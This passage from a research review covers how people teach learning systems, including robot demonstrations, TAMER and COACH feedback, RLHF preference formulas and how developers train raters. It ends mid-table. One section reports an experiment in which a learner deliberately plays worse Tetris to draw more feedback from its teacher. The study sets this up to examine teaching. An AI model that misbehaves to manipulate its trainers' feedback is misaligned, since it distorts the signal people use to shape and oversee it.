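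For learners like these, a good teacher varies the situation while keeping the method constant. Spreading demonstrations over the corners is therefore compatible with the finding that variation ruins the data. Sakr and colleagues varied where a movement starts, whereas the damaging variation in the 2026 simulation was in how the arm moved, gripped or timed its actions. The simulated demonstrations also began at random positions, even in the condition where everything else stayed the same.

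Guidance can also be physical. *Training Human Teacher to Improve Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sakr, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reported a pilot study of people learning to guide a robot's arm. Freeman's *Train to Train* describes nine novices in three groups. One group learned by trying the task themselves, one by watching, and one with a hand-over-hand method. The hand-over-hand group looked best on two measures, path length and similarity to an expert's path. With so few people in each group, one unusually skilled person could have produced the difference. Both measures also describe the novices' movements, not the performance of a robot trained on them.

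Sakr's 2025 thesis, *Democratizing robot learning*, reports that all three approaches improved the quality of demonstrations, including discovery training, in which people practise and reflect on how it went. The PR2 experiment also encouraged reflection, which may partly explain why this result is more favourable to practice than the 2026 study's.

### Teaching skill, or the researchers' answer?

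Some of the guided groups may have learned what the researchers wanted instead of how to teach. This matters most in *Training People to Reward Robots*, where 20 novices used a slider to score a robot's movements so that it could learn to reach a point. Each person gave eight scores, the minimum the robot needed to learn. The formula for the correct score penalized distance from the target and large movements, regardless of their direction.

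This seems odd, but it happens because a movement towards the target is rewarded at the next step, when the robot is closer and the distance penalty is smaller. The learner adds up these later rewards itself. A person who gives a low score to a movement in the wrong direction is sensibly judging its long-term value, but the score was meant to reflect only the immediate reward. The formula also gave the lowest score, −100, to a movement that reached the target in one large jump, which an untrained person would be very unlikely to guess.

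After training, the guided group's scores were 83% closer to the formula, and the error in their robots' paths fell by 89%. Sun and colleagues also tested a skill the training had not covered, reaching a line. On this skill, the guided group's scores were 64% closer to the correct ones. The error in the robots' paths fell by 70%, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The researchers suggest that several policies earn the same reward on this task, which would make their measures of the robot's performance less sensitive.

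The unguided group didn't improve on either skill, but nobody had told them the scoring rule. The arrow-drawing experiments by Zhu and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. On the physical arm, the correct arrow covered a fifth of the remaining distance to the target. An arrow drawn all the way to the target would have been scored as a large error, even though a robot following it could have reached the target sooner.

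In these experiments, guidance partly replaced the teacher's standard with the researchers'. This is useful if the researchers know the right answer, but it is not evidence that the teacher can convey a goal of their own. The same question comes up when companies train raters to match reference answers. The 2026 study largely avoids the problem because its score depends on whether the robot picked up the object, so a guided person's robot could not score well just because the person had learned a convention.

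### Help during recording, and other learners

Leaving the guidance on during the final recordings, which might be a simpler way to collect good data, gave results close to the unguided group's. Sun and colleagues compared their trained teachers with ten new people who used ARCap, an existing system that gives live warnings in a headset when people move too fast, risk a collision, make a movement that the robot can't copy, or have a poor view of the scene. These people had the same amount of practice and kept the warnings during the final recordings. Their robots succeeded on 20% of attempts with the prism, 27% with the cube and none with the two objects.

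ARCap's warnings help people record movements that a robot can carry out. A robot could already carry out the unguided group's demonstrations, so it makes sense that the warnings added little. The people trained beforehand and the people helped as they recorded also received different advice, so the comparison doesn't show that training beforehand is better. A fairer test would leave Sun and colleagues' own cues on while people recorded the final demonstrations.

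Specialists also had to prepare those cues by choosing the path, the faces to grip and the reference speed for this robot and this table. Each guided person then gave 90 practice demonstrations that no robot learned from, three times as many as a single task's training set. That is little extra work for someone who will record demonstrations for months, but it is probably not worth it for someone who wants to teach a kitchen robot to load one dishwasher.

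The skill people gain from training may also suit only one kind of robot policy. All the robots in the 2026 study used the same type, a diffusion model that produces a short sequence of movements at a time, and learned each task or route from 30 demonstrations. Sun and colleagues chose 30 because it was the smallest number that worked reliably with this policy. A different policy, or the same one trained on thousands of demonstrations, might handle varied demonstrations well or even benefit from them. People who had learned to repeat one movement precisely might then have no advantage over beginners.

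The 2025 study provides some evidence that the best way to teach depends on the learner and the job. The researchers trained another ten people to demonstrate movements instead of scoring them. On the practised skill, robots taught by demonstration stayed closer to the ideal path for about the first 2.8 seconds, and then robots taught with rewards did better. Researchers could find out how much of a person's teaching skill is general by training people to teach one learner and then asking them to teach another, which Sun and colleagues list among the questions for future work.

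## Rewarding and punishing a learner whose behaviour is changing

Parents applaud a one-year-old for walking across a room but not a ten-year-old, because the ten-year-old has long been able to walk. People who teach AI systems with rewards and punishments also seem to adjust their feedback to what the learner can already do, so a change in their feedback doesn't necessarily mean that they have changed how they teach. This problem is less common with demonstrations, because a person can show a robot how to lift a block without considering how well it already lifts blocks.

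### How TAMER learns from key presses

TAMER, which takes the action with the highest predicted reward, treats feedback as a score that an action deserves, regardless of what the learner usually does. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested it on Tetris, the game in which a player stacks falling pieces to complete horizontal lines. The learner chooses where each piece lands. While the next piece is falling, the teacher can press one key to reward the last placement or another to punish it, and extra presses make the signal stronger. The software adds up the presses for the last placement to get a number, such as +2 or −1, and moves its model's prediction towards that number. In simplified form, the adjustment is:

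new prediction = old prediction + step size × (actual feedback − old prediction)

If the model predicts a reward of 1 for a placement and the teacher gives it 3, a step size of 0.1 raises the prediction to 1.2. The model works from features of the board, so its predictions for similar placements rise too. The software skips the adjustment when the teacher presses nothing, because she may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped teaching.

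TAMER chooses the action with the highest immediate reward and doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that the teacher has already considered where an action will lead. The two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, which used a virtual animal-training task, offer some support for this. People's feedback looked more like comments on individual actions than like rewards for the learner to maximise.

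Nine people taught TAMER to play Tetris, and their learners cleared an average of about 66 lines in the third game. Most of the teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could train the learner to play any better. Someone who only counted key presses might have mistaken this for boredom.

### Misbehaving for attention

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) used TAMER and Tetris to study what makes people give more feedback. The participants, undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, practised briefly before recording began, so the data exclude whatever they learned in their first few minutes.

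One experiment tested whether people give different feedback when they know they are teaching. The researchers told 27 people that their feedback would train the learner, and told 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups were actually training a live learner. The researchers' main prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the learner played reasonably well. To track each learner's progress, they saved a copy of its model after every 80 moves and had the copy play 20 games.

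The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and their learners played about equally well. Both results were more than four times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed, given a standard assumption about how large a difference to expect (the Bayes factors were 4.67 for feedback and 4.28 for performance). Because both groups watched a player that was improving, the experiment doesn't show how people respond to improvement.

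The other experiment tested whether a learner could get more feedback by playing badly. For 19 people, the learner always made the move with the highest predicted reward. For 30 people, it tended to make worse moves when they gave less feedback. For another 30, it made just as many bad moves, but at times that depended on a different participant's feedback. Comparing the two groups of 30 would show whether it mattered that the learner was responding to its own teacher.

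The researchers expected the learners that responded to silence to receive the most feedback and learn the most. Across all participants, the amount of feedback didn't reliably differ between the kinds of learner, and both misbehaving kinds ended up worse at Tetris than the well-behaved kind. Every learner made its best moves in the test games, so continued misbehaviour doesn't explain the difference in skill.

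The researchers then looked only at successful teachers, whose learners consistently cleared more than ten lines per game. This left 16 people with well-behaved learners and ten in each of the other groups. Among these, people whose learner responded to their silence gave marginally more feedback than people with a well-behaved learner (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour can increase a teacher's attention, but the evidence is weak because the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and the misbehaviour may have affected which teachers succeeded.

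It isn't clear why the misbehaving learners learned less. Feedback on terrible moves may not help a learner choose between two good ones, or frustrated teachers may have given worse feedback. The researchers suggest relabelling every recorded move with one fixed scoring rule and retraining the learners. If the misbehaving learners still did worse, the cause would be their moves rather than the teachers' feedback. The same check would be useful in almost any experiment where the teacher and the learner change together.

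How much feedback people give also depends on things that have nothing to do with skill. People gave less feedback in the second experiment, where the instructions were to press a key if they felt it was necessary, than in the first, where the instructions were to press it if the learner had made a good or bad move. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum taught a learner to play a version of Super Mario. Visitors gave slightly more feedback when they were competing with friends and relatives and could see on the screen how well those people's learners were doing, but their own learners didn't score reliably higher.

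### One step, three different ratings

Several earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as a learner improves. They might be responding to the improvement, or they might be tired. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) separated these explanations by keeping the action the same and changing what the learner had done before it.

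Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishments such as scolding) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's movements. In the first two rounds, some people saw it walk straight across the green squares, some saw it take a safe but slow route, and others saw it take the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the slow route. The table shows how people rated its first step.

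| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the slow, safe route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. The second and third groups didn't reliably differ. Everyone had already rated two rounds, so differences in fatigue or practice probably don't explain the result. The researchers had also told people beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and these labels may have added to the effect. But the labels were information about the learner, so people were still reacting to what they thought the dog could do.

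MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback of this kind resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the learner chooses each action.

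Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the slow route is worth 6 and the shortest safe route is worth 10. The advantage of the slow route depends on the dog's habits:

| What the dog usually does | Average value | Advantage of the slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the green squares 90% of the time and takes the slow route 10% of the time | 0.6 | +5.4 |
| Always takes the slow route | 6 | 0 |
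| Always takes the shortest safe route | 10 | −4 |

A teacher who follows this rule praises the slow route at first and ignores it once it is a habit. If the dog returns to it after learning a better route, she punishes the dog. Her feedback on the same action changes from praise to punishment, but her rule and her goal stay the same.

Real people don't follow the rule this closely. It predicts a rating of about zero for a dog that takes the slow route for the third time in a row, but people gave that dog −18.3. That is lower than the rating for a dog that had got worse, although the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps people were disappointed that the dog wasn't improving. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, but much weaker evidence for this formula.

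### When a small reward weakens good behaviour

A teacher who gradually praises less can make TAMER unlearn the right behaviour. Suppose a robot predicts a reward of 4 for staying still and 2 for driving forward, so it correctly stays still. The teacher thinks the robot has nearly learned this and gives it a reward of only 1. With a step size of 0.75, the prediction for staying still becomes 4 + 0.75 × (1 − 4) = 1.75. This is less than 2, so the robot drives forward. The teacher meant "good, carry on", but TAMER used the small reward as evidence that staying still was worth less than predicted. If the teacher had given no feedback, the prediction would have stayed at 4, because TAMER ignores silence.

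MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't try to predict the teacher's feedback. It uses the feedback to change the policy directly:

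change in policy = step size × feedback × (direction that makes the action more likely ÷ probability of the action)

The policy here is a set of adjustable numbers that determine how likely each action is. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the learner trying some actions more often than others. Any reward for staying still, however small, makes the learner more likely to stay still, so the TurtleBot's mistake can't happen in this way.

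In theory, if the teacher's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The same is true if she scores each action by its total value, Q, without comparing it to the learner's usual behaviour, because subtracting the same amount from every action's score in a situation doesn't change the average direction of the updates. Either way, she has to estimate how the learner will behave next, which she can only do by watching it. But as the dog ratings suggest, people's feedback may not match either quantity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 extension of COACH, also builds on the idea that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage.

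COACH learned five behaviours on the TurtleBot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, though it tended to forget earlier lessons, and failed at the two that the teacher built up from parts. The teacher was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used the strategies it was designed for, so a beginner might not do as well.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people who scored learners in three video games for five or ten minutes per game. The same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour at different times. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the learner to go straight for the goal. They deal with this changing feedback by comparing only scores that a person gave within a few seconds of each other.

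Suppose a teacher first gives 0.6 for wandering and 0.9 for heading towards a treasure. Later she expects more, and gives −0.2 and 0.5 for the same behaviours. A model fitted to the raw scores would rate early wandering (0.6) above late treasure-seeking (0.5), even though she preferred treasure-seeking in both periods. Ji and Chen therefore take ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and turn every pair into a preference label. Two scores count as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the full range. The labels train a reward model, which the learner keeps practising with after the teacher leaves.

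For the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, this method worked better than fitting the raw scores in all three games. For all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game. Combining the outputs of all 50 people's reward models gave the best results overall. The learners did worse when the researchers dropped the five-second limit, which suggests that the inconsistency is related to time and isn't just random noise. But if people's expectations were rising, they should have given the same behaviour lower scores later on, and Ji and Chen don't report testing this. A teacher whose attention varied could also produce similar data.

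### What teachers think the learner has learned

To reward improvement, a teacher needs some idea of what the learner can already do. Ho, Cushman and colleagues observe in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* that how people reward and punish depends on what they expect of the learner. These expectations change during teaching and can be wrong.

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, trying out actions and gradually estimating how much total reward each one leads to. People gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline during the session. In interviews, participants said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping,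 even though Sophie didn't respond to it straight away.

Thomaz and colleagues plausibly explain the rise as a change in people's understanding of the learner, but Sophie was also getting better, so there may have been more to reward. The opposite trend in the Tetris experiment, where teachers stopped giving feedback after a few games, may have come from a difference between the learners. TAMER soon plays about as well as its teacher can make it, whereas Sophie explored almost at random and then seemed to improve in sudden jumps. The rise in rewards over time also didn't suit Sophie's software, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than late ones.

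People's use of object-specific rewards is better evidence that the teachers themselves learned something. People could click on an object, such as the bowl, to give a reward about that object. They often did this to suggest what Sophie should do next, and 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, but the software treated these rewards like any others. Many people used the feature at first and then gave up on it, and several said that it didn't seem to work. It had never worked during the session, so Sophie's progress can't easily explain why they stopped. They had learned something about how Sophie learns, which is part of teaching skill.

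People also adapt to robots that aren't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on robot teaching and sorted them by when the robot's software updates. Some robots never update, some update once after the teaching is over, and some update between attempts. None of the robots relied purely on continuous updates, though people might expect a pupil to learn in roughly that way. The review also recorded when the teacher would first have seen a sign of learning, which isn't necessarily when the learning happened.

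In several of the experiments with robots that never updated, scripted movements or glances led people to exaggerate their actions, adjust their timing and modify their demonstrations. None of these changes could affect what the robot did later. Similarly, when the Waterloo students taught Pepper to clean, its closing performance only looked like learning.

When a robot updated only after the teaching was over, people tended to give it repetitive demonstrations, probably because they couldn't see what it still needed. In one experiment, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, so it seemed to be learning as it went. People who taught it placed more importance on varying their demonstrations than people whose robot stayed put did, even though neither robot updated until later.

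Dallas and colleagues took their papers from the reference list of a single earlier survey, and some of their categories contain only two or three papers, so the review is better for showing that these effects exist than for estimating how common they are. It suggests that researchers should report what teachers saw the learner do, as well as what the learner learned. This also applies to studies in which raters compare a chatbot's answers, because raters too form beliefs about what the model can do.

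### Telling a reaction from a new skill

Teachers who do better when they can see what the learner knows may be responding to useful information without having become more skilled. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tested how much this information helps. Participants taught a learner by demonstration which of three bins each object belonged in. Objects in an inner ring went in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring went in the bin with the same shape. In one condition, the learner guessed the bin for each object before the participant demonstrated the answer.

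Eighty-seven people taught a virtual learner online, first without seeing its guesses and then seeing them. One group's learner started with a strong preference for the nearest bin. When these people could see the guesses, they gave more examples from the outer ring, and the learner became more accurate. A second group's learner had no initial preference, and seeing the guesses made no difference to its accuracy. A third group's learner couldn't take shape into account. When these people saw its guesses, they gave it more examples and it became less accurate, but they got a more realistic idea of how little it had learned about the outer ring.

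The guesses always came in the second round, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already seen the guesses could have applied what they learned to a later round without them. But practice alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because everyone had the same number of rounds and only one group's learners became more accurate.

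The researchers also had 17 students teach a PR2 robot that strongly preferred the nearest bin. In the second round, the robot turned its head towards the bin it expected the student to choose. Nine students realised that the gaze was related to what the robot believed. They gave more examples from the outer ring, and the robot became more accurate. The other eight thought the robot was nodding or just watching, and neither they nor their robots improved, although they had practised just as much. The groups were tiny, and the nine may already have been better at working out how robots learn. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing what the robot believed helped, and that repetition alone did little.

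The experiment doesn't show whether the nine students gained a lasting skill, because nobody asked them to teach another robot without the gaze. Sun and colleagues tested for this by switching off their headset cues and having people teach new tasks.

When an experienced teacher's rewards and punishments have changed, researchers can test why by giving her a new, untrained learner. If her feedback goes back to what it was at the start, she was probably reacting to the first learner's progress. If it stays different, she has changed. She may have become more skilled, or she may be expecting too much of a beginner, so the researchers would also need to check whether the second learner learns more than the first did.

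Knox and Stone collected data of this kind in 2009. Nineteen people trained learners on Mountain Car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. Each person trained three learners, one after another. The AI students and researchers among them received the same advice each time, and their instructions included "Expect to get better as a trainer as you progress". The published results combine the second and third learners and treat the first as practice, so they don't show whether the trainers got better.

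## Training people who compare AI outputs

Suppose a rater has to pick the better of two video clips of a delivery van. In the first, the van collects two coins but ends up further from its destination. In the second, it drives straight towards the destination and collects nothing. She could sensibly choose either, depending on whether she judges what the van has earned or how well it is driving. The learning algorithm has to rely on an assumption about which of these she judged, and if that assumption is wrong, the system may learn the wrong goal even though her choice was sensible.

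When a formula for people's preferences doesn't describe them well, researchers usually look for a better formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead kept the formula and trained people to follow it.

### Two ways to compare two paths

The most common formula uses partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. The alternative uses regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available and adds up the shortfalls. If every action has a predictable result, regret simplifies to:

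regret = best possible total from the start − (reward collected so far + best possible total from where the clip ends)

Suppose the van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin (which then disappears) and gains 50 for reaching its destination, six moves away. The best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Each clip shows three moves.

| | Van goes for the coins | Van heads for the destination |
|---|---|---|
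| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 9 | 3 |
| Best possible total from there | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

Both formulas turn the difference between the clips into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The rater has an 88% chance of picking the clip with the coins under partial return, and a 98% chance of picking the other clip under regret.

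Regret is the advantage function with the sign reversed and the best possible behaviour in place of the learner's usual behaviour. It takes more computing, because the software has to work out the best possible behaviour for every reward function it considers. This is one reason partial return remains popular.

The two formulas agree if both clips start in the same place and run until the task ends. The choice between them also makes little difference when raters compare single, complete chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when language models do longer tasks. For example, a rater who sees only the first hour of a coding agent's work might have to choose between a program that already runs and a better design that doesn't run yet.

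### Teaching people the formula

In the main training experiment, everyone first learned the rules and point values of a van game like this one. One group then learned to calculate partial return, which the researchers called "score so far". People in this group compared six pairs of paths without guidance, saw a worked example, and compared two more sets of six pairs with feedback on each answer. A second group had the same practice with regret, which the researchers taught as the "biggest possible final score". A control group learned neither formula. Each group had ten people, recruited online. Everyone then labelled 50 new pairs without feedback.

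The researchers tried three other approaches. In the first, they displayed the calculations next to each pair of paths. This is only possible in an experiment, because it requires the reward function that the learner is supposed to discover. In the second, they trained people on the van game and then had them label paths in a space game with different point values. In the third, they skipped the training and changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making. The table shows how often people's labels matched the formula the researchers were aiming for.

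| What the researchers changed | Formula | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the calculations | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people on a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
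| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Untrained people's labels were already closer to regret than to partial return, which left less room for regret training to change them. Regret training had no effect when people applied it to a new game. The people who received it found it harder to focus and rated themselves as worse at the calculation than the group that learned partial return, so they may have been tired or overloaded.

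The differences in the main training experiment were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the tests treat every label as a separate observation, although each person gave 50. With only ten people per group, the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 people for poor understanding or inattention, including nine of 19 in the control group but only one of 11 in the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the rules of the game, which would account for part of the effect. It can't account for all of it, because better knowledge of the rules should have made people's labels fit both formulas better, and each group's labels fitted its own formula best.

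Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third formula, based on where the van ends up. The question reliably moved people's labels towards regret instead.

### Did the learned rewards improve?

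The researchers split the labels into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each, and worked out how a van that maximised it would drive. They counted the driving as near-optimal if it closed at least 90% of the gap between random driving and the best possible driving. With the regret formula, labels from people who had learned regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels.

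Training in partial return had the opposite result. People's labels matched the formula much better, but the rewards learned from them were worse than the control group's. The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned rewards, but its results table contradicts this.

The likely cause is a weakness of partial return that training can't fix. Because only differences in reward matter, labels for pairs of three-move paths can't reveal that the learner's estimate is, say, 10 points too high for every move. A van with that estimate would go round in circles, like the agents that Knox and Stone described. Only pairs in which one path ends early can reveal the mistake, and the experiment seems to have had too few of the right kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for paths that reached the destination early, the results improved for every group.

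In the space game, both kinds of training led to better learned rewards, even though regret training hadn't brought people's labels any closer to regret. This is hard to explain if training helps by bringing labels closer to the measure being taught. The researchers compared the learned rewards by eye from graphs, and this result may be a sign that those comparisons are noisy with so few people.

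### What raters believe about the learner

Regret is calculated as if the learner will behave perfectly after the clip ends, but a rater may doubt that it will. A short road along a cliff edge is the best route for a perfect driver but a dangerous one for a car that sometimes swerves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge an action by what they believe this particular learner would do next.

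They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy that training on the given pairs could produce, which may be far from perfect. They then prove a limit on the harm from a mistaken belief:

loss in expected reward ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the gap between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9 and the rater is wrong by 2 points, the learner loses at most 20 points. If she is wrong about several actions, the limit depends on her largest error. A refined version accounts for how often the learner reaches each situation, so a mistake about a road it rarely takes matters little. The proof assumes that raters never choose at random, and that the learner obeys every label and stores a separate choice for each situation. It gives the worst case and doesn't predict the typical loss.

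In a simulation, a learner had to cross a grid with two cliffs, and some fraction of its moves were random. A simulated rater labelled paths using an assumption, sometimes wrong, about how large that fraction was. When no moves were random, the average score was 7.92 if the rater assumed this and 3.47 if it assumed half were random. When half the moves were random, the score was −7.36 if the rater assumed this and −8.45 if it assumed none were. The correct assumption did best at three of the four rates of random moves. The exception was 10%, where assuming no random moves did better than assuming the true rate.

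The human study used videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car was faster and the other more cautious. For example, one car overtook a slow driver and the other stayed behind. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

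People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group reliably differed from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so it doesn't show what happens when raters are less sure. Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car. In written comments just after the videos, people who had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car's skills. But a crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Showing some people a crash by a different car would help separate the two explanations.

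Dandekar and colleagues recommend either telling raters about the learner's known limitations, or alternating between training and labelling and showing raters clips of the current policy before each round. The clips should be a representative sample, since a company could use flattering ones to get the labels it wants. This advice fits the earlier finding that people teach better when they can see what a learner has understood, but nobody in this study labelled for a learner that was being trained at the time.

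The advice also doesn't quite follow from the theory. Raters should ideally base their beliefs on how the learner will behave after training, and the current policy may be much clumsier. A rater who watches an early version crash might steer the learner away from routes it could soon handle. In the simulation, underestimating a capable learner led to poor results. It would probably help to also tell raters how much the learner is likely to improve.

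### How developers train their raters

The training in these experiments took about an hour at most, and the goal was a set of point values. Companies train raters for much longer, on questions that have no official score.

In OpenAI's early papers, raters were supposed to learn the researchers' own standard. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the 2020 paper on summarising text, which aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". For the 2022 paper on following instructions, the researchers used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters, and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers didn't select raters for agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, although the researchers also discussed hard cases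 with them.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained people to grade chatbot answers in 47 language varieties for fluency, tone and local knowledge. Expert raters attended live training sessions and took practice tests using answers the researchers had already graded. Anyone who scored below 80% had to retrain. Once they began work, the experts had two or three question-and-answer sessions a week. Raters from an outside supplier took the supplier's quizzes before taking the same tests, and had one session a week. Meta compared their grades with the experts' to find systematic mistakes.

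The raters' agreement averaged 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters for an earlier dataset covering ten languages reached 0.54, but they judged different qualities on a different scale. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report agreement before training, so it's impossible to tell how much the training, the selection tests and the detailed grading guide each contributed. Raters who study the same guide will also tend to make the same mistakes where the guide is wrong.

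Other developers rely more on selection. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, raters had to complete a calibration phase, and only those who agreed closely enough with experts' labels moved on to the actual rating. Toxic and controversial prompts went only to raters from one of the project's own institutes, who had extra training in ethics and safety.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) handles disagreement after labelling. Three to five people score each pair of answers, and the final label is the rounded average of the three scores that agree most. If five people give scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the first answer, the first three scores produce a label of 2, and the two people who preferred the second answer have no effect on it. This may remove careless mistakes, but it could just as easily remove a minority's considered opinion.

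Published descriptions can also leave out the people who compare answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that Meta described its screening tests for the people who worked on Llama 2, but it is unclear whether those who compared answers took them. Meta's later Llama papers don't clarify this.

### Whose judgment is in the labels?

If designers choose raters who agree with them and correct those who don't, the labels will mostly reflect the designers' judgment. Coyne argues that whether this is a problem depends on what the raters are for. A company can reasonably ask raters to copy its taste in style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. But if it hires pharmacists to check advice about doses, training them to give the designers' answers would waste their expertise. And if it wants raters to represent the public on a political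 controversy, selecting those who agree with the designers defeats the purpose. A company that still presented the result as the public's view would be avoiding responsibility for its own decision.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their kind of training changes how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. For example, a diner might say that the burger tasted better than the salad but that ordering the salad would have been the better decision. Her tastes are the same in both answers, and a listener can learn from either if he knows whether she was judging the taste or the decision.

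The experiments give this reply some support. People who learned regret produced labels from which the software could better recover the van game's point values, so training can help people communicate a goal. But the researchers supplied that goal by teaching everyone the same point values at the start. Nobody measured what the participants themselves wanted, so the experiments couldn't have detected a change in it.

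The control group said which path they preferred, while the trained groups said which path had the higher "score so far" or "biggest possible final score". A person can work out the answer to either of these by arithmetic and still prefer the other path. The trained groups also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for people who had learned regret and 4.2 for people who had learned partial return. The partial-return group apparently kept some of their own opinions and labelled against them. This fits the claim that training leaves people's views intact, but it also means that their labels no longer directly record those views. A developer who later reused the labels with a different formula would misread them.

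The reply also depends on people having a preference before they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make one up on the spot, especially on questions about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Training might shape a rater's opinion on which of two answers is more harmful if she had no settled opinion before.

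Most company training teaches people what counts as a good answer as well as how to express a preference. Meta's guide to tone, for example, reserves its top grade for answers with features such as insightful follow-up questions. A rater who finds follow-up questions annoying has to set her own taste aside. Meta may be right about what most users like, but it has replaced her standard with its own.

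A better test would start with goals that people already have, such as having their kitchen tidied a certain way. Researchers could teach half of them a formula, train a separate robot on each person's labels, and let everyone watch their own robot at work. If the people who had learned the formula were happier with their robots, the training would have helped them get what they wanted. The researchers should also ask everyone to describe a tidy kitchen before and after the training, in case the training changed what they wanted.

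## Accuracy and standards over long runs of labelling

After training, a rater may judge thousands of items with nobody correcting her. Most raters seem to stay about as accurate as they were at the start. But they often answer differently when they see the same item again, and some change their minds about what they are looking for.

### Months of steady accuracy

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked whether those questions and answers were correct. The table covers people who completed at least 100 tasks, each of which contained several items and took three or four minutes.

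| Job | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
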